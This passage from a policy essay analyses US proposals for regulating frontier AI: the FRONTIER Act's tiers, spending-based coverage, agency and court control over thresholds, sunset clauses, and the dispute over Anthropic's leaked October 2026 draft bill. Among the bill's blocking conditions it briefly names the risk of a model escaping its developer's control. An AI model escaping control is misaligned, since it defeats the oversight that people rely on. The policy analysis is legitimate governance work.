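The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill from July, would add more tiers. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes them from the sponsors' summary. Large developers would have to publish a framework that covers their risk thresholds, the security of their weights and their release decisions. The largest would also have to hire independent verification organisations to assess them continually. An under secretary of commerce would license these organisations and could adjust the thresholds by rule.

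The bill measures a developer's size partly by its spending. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Unlike a revenue test, a spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no products to sell.

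Licensing the verifiers matters because developers choose and hire them. An auditor with no licence to lose could win customers by asking easy questions. But the tiers set the burden by company size rather than hazard, so a small company with a very dangerous model would escape the outside checks. A control on a named ability would therefore need an exception to the tiers that covered developers of any size.

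### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and make the company the main object of regulation. Their sample wording covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have to manage the risks of all its frontier AI work, including how it trained, stored and used its models.

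They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug manufacturers. A regulator can approve a drug as a product, because the pills don't become more dangerous after they leave the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank manages its money badly. Similarly, an AI company's risks depend on its security, its staff and the way its systems work together. In one example, a company has a highly capable agent that lacks information about making biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own, but the two could be dangerous together.

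This approach handles several of the six cases well. A large developer couldn't escape its duties by keeping a model in-house, distilling it or selling it in two versions. It would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one wouldn't bring the company under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do.

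But the university with a genome model would spend far less than $1 billion, as would a start-up that distilled a competitor's model or the programmer who gave an old model new software. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an influential developer that a test of company size can miss. They also object that such a test can include huge companies that merely experiment with AI. The $1 billion figure avoids this second problem because it counts only spending on AI research.

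Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to frontier risks, and estimate that only five to ten American companies develop systems that pose them. Their approach would be useful early in an adaptation buffer, when only those companies have a new ability, but would become less effective as the ability spread. It could also become much broader than a capability control, because a duty to manage all the risks of a company's work gives a regulator authority over far more than biological weapons.

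### Who may move the line

Most of these laws need somebody to update them. A legislature can do this with the most authority, and in public, but it may take years. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how an American agency can act faster. It normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them, and then wait at least another 30 days before the rule takes effect. This takes from several months to several years, and a White House review of an important rule can add several more months. An agency can skip some of these steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for part of its restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

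Courts may also undo the update. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. A court upheld the department's figure because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended this kind of deference to agencies in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A judge hearing the same dispute today would decide which reading was better, unless Congress had clearly authorised the department to define the term.

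If Congress regulated "frontier models" without naming an agency to define them, a developer could challenge every new definition in court. If Congress authorised an agency to change only the compute figure, the agency might not be able to start counting inference or distillation, even after training compute stopped being a useful measure. Exporters had this problem when Congress wrote MTOPS into law. Congress could solve it by letting the agency choose any definition, but that would also let officials expand the control, and the Supreme Court has become less willing to let Congress delegate such large decisions.

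A standards body would bring more technical knowledge. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to work with companies on a definition based on dangerous capabilities and to update it regularly. Lawfare describes a stronger version, in which AI developers would belong to a self-regulatory organisation. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The organisation could keep up with new models more easily than a legislature. But its members would have an incentive to favour boundaries that suited their own products or kept out new competitors, so the supervisor would need enough expertise to overrule them.

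An automatic formula removes much of this discretion. For example, a law could set its compute threshold at one-tenth of the largest training run in the world. If that run used $2 \times 10^{27}$ operations, the threshold would be $2 \times 10^{26}$. If the largest run grew fourfold over the next year, the threshold would rise to $8 \times 10^{26}$. But one company's enormous training run would free its rivals from the law, even though their models hadn't changed. Basing the formula on the fifth-largest run would reduce this effect. The regulator would still need reliable figures for each run, including foreign ones.

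Such a formula suits a frontier target. For a fixed capability, the formula would have to lower the threshold as training methods improve, and nobody can measure those improvements precisely enough to write them into law. LawAI's paper suggests another kind of moving boundary, based on what regulators know. American law on toxic substances treats a chemical as new unless it appears on an official list of chemicals that companies have already made. Similarly, models could leave the frontier category once officials understood them. This makes sense for unknown risks but not for known hazards, because officials might understand how a model helps a novice make smallpox and still have good reason to keep it restricted.

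### Sunsets and closed lists

A sunset clause ends a control on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This reverses the usual advantage of existing laws, because supporters have to win another vote while opponents only have to wait. Sunset clauses are useful for limiting the expansion of controls, but they don't work reliably. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001, it gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

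A sunset can also cause erosion, because a deadlocked Congress might let a control lapse while the hazard was still serious. The testing office might then lose its staff, even if Congress later restored the control. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting restrictions expire but keeping the authority to test models, so that officials would still have evidence to present when Congress debated renewal.

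A closed list of harms limits the purpose of a control rather than its duration. An agency could change the compute figure or the test tasks as models improved, but it couldn't add a new kind of harm. Judges could also more easily decide whether an official has added a hazard than whether a threshold is too low. The drawback is that covering a new hazard requires new legislation. A short list therefore works best when the legislature has thought carefully about what belongs on it.

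### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

A draft bill leaked in October 2026 brought many of these choices into one debate. On 16 October, Reuters relayed a Politico report that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that it wrote the draft. A spokesperson said it contained proposals the company had been advocating since June (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

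The draft used one criterion for the models it covered and a much narrower one for the models the government could block. A model counted as frontier if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The EU uses the same figure, which is a tenth of the one in the American state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

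*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk met three conditions. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that all three conditions held.

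David Sacks, the Trump adviser, attacked the wider line on 17 October, writing that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups. He was right that the threshold could cover some start-ups. If $10^{26}$ operations cost about $100 million in 2025, as Pistillo and Villalobos estimated, $10^{25}$ cost about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Cheaper chips will let many more afford it. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, since many start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train a large one. A higher threshold or a condition on spending could exempt most of the start-ups that do.

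Safety advocates criticized the narrower line and the procedure behind it. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

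The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. But it gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. If the federal rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. Hashim did praise the provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

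*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply posted by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. He described the draft as a starting point for discussion and said it left out some of what the company wanted. He accepted that the language on state law needed revision, and said the new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. On blocking, he wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can when a workplace is dangerous, but he also wanted to prevent abuse of such a substantial power. He said the draft's risk thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

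The draft, however, uses the California figures for a different purpose. In California, they define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and report on, so a high figure spares companies some paperwork about smaller risks. In the draft, the same figure determines when the government may stop a release, and the added requirement of imminence could matter even more than the number of deaths. If a model led to one extra biological attack every ten years, thousands of people might die, but the department would struggle to prove that an attack was imminent. The list of three risks also omits chemical weapons. As Stanciuc describes it, the government could not use this power to block a model that only helped someone make a nerve agent, however many people the agent might kill.

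Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace safety, because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He would let the government stop a model first and defend its decision in court soon afterwards. He points out that officials did something similar in June, but without a proper procedure, when they made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. Hashim thinks that episode shaped the draft, which he sees as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government.

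That fear is understandable after the June directive, but the two sides may be closer on procedure than they sound. The workplace law that Cimino's comparison recalls lets the government ask a judge for a temporary order before the judge hears from the employer. A similar order for AI models could last a few days, until both sides had presented their evidence. The government could then act in an emergency, but it could not keep a model off the market without giving reasons.

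It is less clear whether the draft would have prevented another directive like the one in June. Stanciuc reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that it wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. If those powers remained, the Commerce Department could avoid the bill's strict test by requiring an export licence instead.

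Sacks and the safety advocates objected to different parts of the bill, so Congress could address much of either complaint without making the other worse. Raising the compute threshold to $10^{26}$ would exempt many start-ups and leave the power to block a dangerous model intact. Licensing the evaluators and easing the burden of proof in court would strengthen that power without covering more companies.
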